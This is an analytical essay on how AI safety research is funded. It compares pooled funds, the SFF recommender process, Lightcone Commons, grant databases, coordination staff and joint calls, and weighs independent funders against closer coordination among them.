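The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025. The project's partners include Canadian and Australian government institutes, UK Research and Innovation, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. DIGIT reported that partners could contribute grants, cloud computing or venture capital, and that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser would sit on an advisory board. Researchers applied for between £50,000 and £1 million, and the institute oversaw the selection. It can also give winners access to computing, and advice from its alignment team.

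The first round supported more than 60 projects, averaging about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen and would only increase the number of vetted teams funded. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in summer 2026. The institute now lists applications as closed and thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

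The AI Safety Fund has fared worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, set it up in October 2023 with philanthropic partners and more than US$10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one group of grantees was chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

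The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines several people's judgements without requiring them to agree. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him for the main round in 2026. The process works roughly as follows:

1. An applicant fills in one form, which also requests a Speculation Grant. About 40 people can make these quick grants, each from a budget of US$400,000 to US$500,000.
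2. A Speculation Grant guarantees the applicant a place in the main round.
3. Recommenders assess the applications in three tracks: a main track, one on freedom and one on fairness. In 2026 there were twelve recommenders.
4. Each recommender estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines these numbers with others from the funders, who can give some recommenders more weight.
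5. The system calculates an allocation for each track and one for a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which represents the recommenders' average view. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains, an organisation's total is the sum of these four amounts.

Suppose a recommender has US$300,000 to allocate. She gives project A 10 points for its first US$100,000, 6 for its second and 2 for its third, and gives project B 8, 5 and 1. By her scores, the best use of her money is US$200,000 for A and US$100,000 for B. A colleague who dislikes both can give his share to project C without reducing A's grant. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore be enough to get a project funded, whereas a project in a Belmont Forum call has to do well in the whole panel's ranking.

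In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended US$63.1 million for 115 grants, more than twice the upper estimate of US$28 million. The freedom track, which SFF had expected to distribute US$2 million to US$4 million, accounted for US$31.2 million. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged in September that the round had caused confusion and delays. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not advance.

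Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar method but aims to take less of everyone's time. It charges funders 5 per cent on top of their grants (3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for the evaluators), with discounts for large funders. Selected grantmakers can pay a project at once and recover the money from its award in the next round. Lightcone also imports applications from other funders, including Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a shared application that distributed US$1 million in July. Its first round closed on 23 August, and by November it expected to grant about US$45 million, roughly twice what it had planned. It had not yet published the results.

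### A common fund

A common pot is much easier for these donors than for national agencies. In SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn provided US$34.1 million and Moskovitz US$29.0 million, and neither needed his own country to receive a matching share of the grants. A common pot also keeps a good project from failing because, for example, its Brazilian partner's national agency has run out of money.

Private donors still disagree about what to fund. Tallinn's priorities include restricting AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches, while Schmidt Sciences' wider portfolio includes work that speeds up AI. If they paid into one fund with one ranking, they would have to settle that disagreement or have one outvote the other. SFF's separate tracks and adjustable weights let donors share an application process while keeping some control over their money.

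Computing credits are harder to pool. Credits for Tinker can't help a team that needs another company's model, just as a Swedish agency's grant may not help a researcher in Kenya. A common fund should therefore record credits separately from cash and not count them at their list price.

It also needs rules for companies. A company that votes on grants could steer money away from research that might embarrass it. The Alignment Project leaves selection to a government institute, while Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies but, by default, donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that its policy grants don't depend on the companies' success. A company can still have influence without a vote, because a fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company may hesitate to offend it.

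Equal shares, which WCRP's sponsors tried, make little sense when one donor can give a hundred times as much as another. Conditional pledges suit such donors better. Tallinn offered the first Lightcone round US$10 million if others gave the same amount, and their tentative pledges came to about US$14.3 million. Such a condition encourages others to give only until they reach the threshold. For a prize for safety inspections between AI companies, Tallinn promised at least US$5 million, plus one dollar for every two that other funders gave, up to a further US$5 million. Each gift from another funder then brings in more money until those gifts total US$10 million.

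A pooled fund can still depend heavily on one donor. Moskovitz supplied 46 per cent of SFF's main round, close to the 48 per cent that WCRP had hoped to get from the United States in 2026. Adding donors may help less than it seems, because many of them hold shares in AI companies and could cut their giving at once if those shares fell sharply. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked an expected US$40 billion a year in giving to two listings. A fund that receives shares should sell enough of them to hold its reserve in cash.

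A common fund seems most useful for small grants, because reviewing them costs a lot relative to the award. The average grantmaking.ai award was US$30,303, so five separate reviews of each project would be hard to justify. Coefficient's US$160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is easily large enough to justify its own investigation.

### Hosted coordination staff

The argument for coordination staff in climate research also applies to AI safety. Two teams may test whether AI models deceive their users but use different prompts and different definitions of deception. If only one team finds deception, no one can tell whether the models or the tests differ, as with the thermometers on the survey ships.

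IGFA suggested spending 1 to 2 per cent of the value of research projects on glue money. Coefficient committed US$351 million in 2025, so 1 to 2 per cent would be US$3.5 million to US$7.0 million. If two-thirds of that went to staff, at US$250,000 each a year including overheads, it would pay for about 9 to 19 people (WCRP has four in Geneva) and leave US$1.2 million to US$2.3 million for workshops.

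The percentage may not apply well to AI safety. It came from a programme in which many field teams had to collect comparable data, while AI safety grants often support whole organisations that coordinate their own staff. Coefficient's total also includes field-building, some of which is already coordination, and multi-year grants. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive US$68 million over three years, for example.

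The amount of coordination needed also depends more on the number of grants than on their value. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had made 1,276 grants by November, worth US$9.15 million in total. A coordination budget of 1 to 2 per cent of that would be US$92,000 to US$183,000, less than the assumed cost of one person, even though BlueDot had made almost seven times as many grants as Coefficient's main AI fund listed for 2025. It would be better to set the budget by listing the tasks and pricing them. A team of five to maintain a grants record, a common application form and agreed testing methods would cost US$1.25 million a year, or 0.36 per cent of Coefficient's 2025 commitments.

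Hiring may be harder than finding the money. A climate agency that couldn't send money abroad could sometimes lend a scientist instead, but Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its own work. AI safety funders will probably find it easier to pay an outside host than to lend their own staff.

The AI Safety Fund shows the danger of relying on one host. After the Meridian Institute closed, an industry body managed grants for research that might criticise its members. IGFA's Oslo procedure would have helped, because it made the lead agency responsible for finding other support. An AI safety version of the procedure should also name a second host in advance.

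### A shared survey of grants

AI safety already has something like IGFA's resource assessment. In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database that by November covered more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, worth US$3.5 billion in total. Trace can include a grant as soon as it is published, so funders do not have to wait years for results the way IGFA's members did.

It can miss what funders don't publish. Coefficient's public database leaves out the US$160 million for Resolution and a grant of more than US$70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money, Trace lists individual grants for only 9 per cent of an estimated US$47 million. Totals can also change after the year ends. Coefficient's 2025 figure for one of its funds fell from US$97 million to US$85 million within two weeks, apparently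 because Coefficient had moved some grants to another year or category.

Funders could fix much of this by sending Manifund a standard file every three months, with confidential grants grouped into totals. The file should separate commitments from payments and name the original donor, so that money passing through two funds counts only once.

AI safety has no equivalent of the other half of IGFA's method, the comparison with stated needs, because no committee sets priorities for the whole field. Funders might learn from a database that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received, say, US$50 million, but they could not tell from it whether that was enough.

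Funders can make the comparison without a single plan. Coefficient already publishes a list of new organisations it wants to support. If five funders published such lists each year with rough costs, anyone could see which needs appeared on several lists but still had no funding. The lists would also show where funders disagree, which an agreed set of priorities would hide.

### A joint call

Joint calls in their original form suit AI safety funders least, because they are slow. The Belmont Forum's Resilience call will have taken at least 28 months from scoping to the start of its projects. A test of a particular AI model may be useless after that long, because the company may have replaced the model several times. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve US$10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety, and BlueDot takes five days on average to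 decide on its smallest grants.

Removing national budgets saves some time, but agreement between funders is still slow. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA offered up to US$10 million in a joint call on the safety of systems with many AI agents. Schmidt's portal gave the deadline as 9 August, while two of the other funders gave 8 August. The funders had promised decisions in the autumn but had announced no winners by 1 November. Two other Schmidt calls had already missed their summer dates.

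Calls for proposals still suit questions that will matter for years, such as the mathematics of alignment, especially when a government wants to support university researchers. The Alignment Project's first round was such a call. Funders can also combine a slow call with fast grants, as SFF and Lightcone do, so a team can begin work while evaluators consider its larger request.

Private donors could be most useful in joint funding calls between governments. A foundation that can pay in any country could cover gaps like the one that stopped P3 in the hypothetical Belmont call. In return, the agencies would promise to follow the panel's ranking. The foundation should limit how much it gives to any one country, as with a balancing pot.

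### The case for closer alignment

Applicants spend a lot of time filling in separate forms. grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33. If each application took a day to write, applicants spent 581 days in total, worth about US$232,000 at US$400 a day, or almost a quarter of the money on offer. Habryka and his colleagues designed Lightcone Commons partly to reduce this burden, and it can use forms that applicants have already written. But a shared form can become longer than any one funder needs, whereas BlueDot's form for small grants takes about 15 minutes.

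Funders also repeat each other's work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research organisation's supporters. Each presumably examined FAR.AI separately. Sharing basic checks, such as those on accounts and legal status, would give funders more time for harder questions. But with over US$30 million committed, more than one funder should probably assess the quality of FAR.AI's research.

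Funding gaps are harder to see from inside one funder. The Long-Term Future Fund gave US$5 million to US$6 million a year until 2024, much of it in small grants, but only US$1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, partly because of friction within its parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. BlueDot's rapid growth filled some of the gap, and the parent organisation has started a successor fund. With a shared list of planned giving, other funders could have seen the gap coming earlier, though none would have been obliged to fill it.

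New donors may gain the most from closer alignment. Garg's warning that giving money away is hard applies especially to people who became rich through shares and have never assessed a grant. Coefficient expects many such donors and is helping its grantees grow now so that they can use the money well. Newcomers who join a pooled fund get experienced evaluators immediately. But if most newcomers rely on the same evaluators, even a large number of them will add little variety to the field.

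### The case for independent funders

Lisa Beckers, who manages the GTR foundation, wants "more independent capital" for people working on AI safety. When the foundation's AI safety fund was new in September, she invited other funders to join, so she is arguing for more sources of money, not for funders working alone. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports disagreement over whether a large influx of money from one company's staff would benefit the recipient organisations. Such donors may share their employer's view of which risks matter, and grantees may hesitate to criticise the company.

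Separate decisions also give unusual ideas more chances. Suppose each funder has a 30 per cent chance of recognising an unusual but valuable project. If four funders judge independently, the chance that at least one will support it is 76 per cent. If all four follow the same adviser, the chance is only 30 per cent.

The same calculation can also support aligning funders' decisions. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, four independent funders have a 19 per cent chance that at least one will do so. The value of independence therefore depends on whether the field loses more from missed opportunities or from harmful projects. For most research the worst outcome is wasted money, which favours independence. Work that could help someone misuse AI, or provoke a hostile public reaction, needs more caution.

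AI safety funders are also less independent of one another than they look. Tallinn and Moskovitz support both SFF and Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, and evaluates applications for Lightcone. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. These connections spread information with little effort, much as IGFA's meetings did, but they can also spread mistakes, since an applicant rejected by one fund may be assessed by the same person at the next.

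A single process can also fail every applicant at once. Ashkie's account of SFF's 2026 round describes delayed decisions and applications that were recommended but did not go forward. Applicants could still seek funding elsewhere, but if every major donor had used that round, a good team might have had to wait months or close.

Funders can share warnings without giving anyone a veto. In 2026 SFF's operating company invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely effects were in dispute. Each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and none of the opinions was binding. The company later had to correct earlier messages in which it had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or block grants. Even an advisory panel can in effect block grants if funders always follow its advice. Funders could show whether this had happened by publishing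 how often they fund a project despite a negative opinion.
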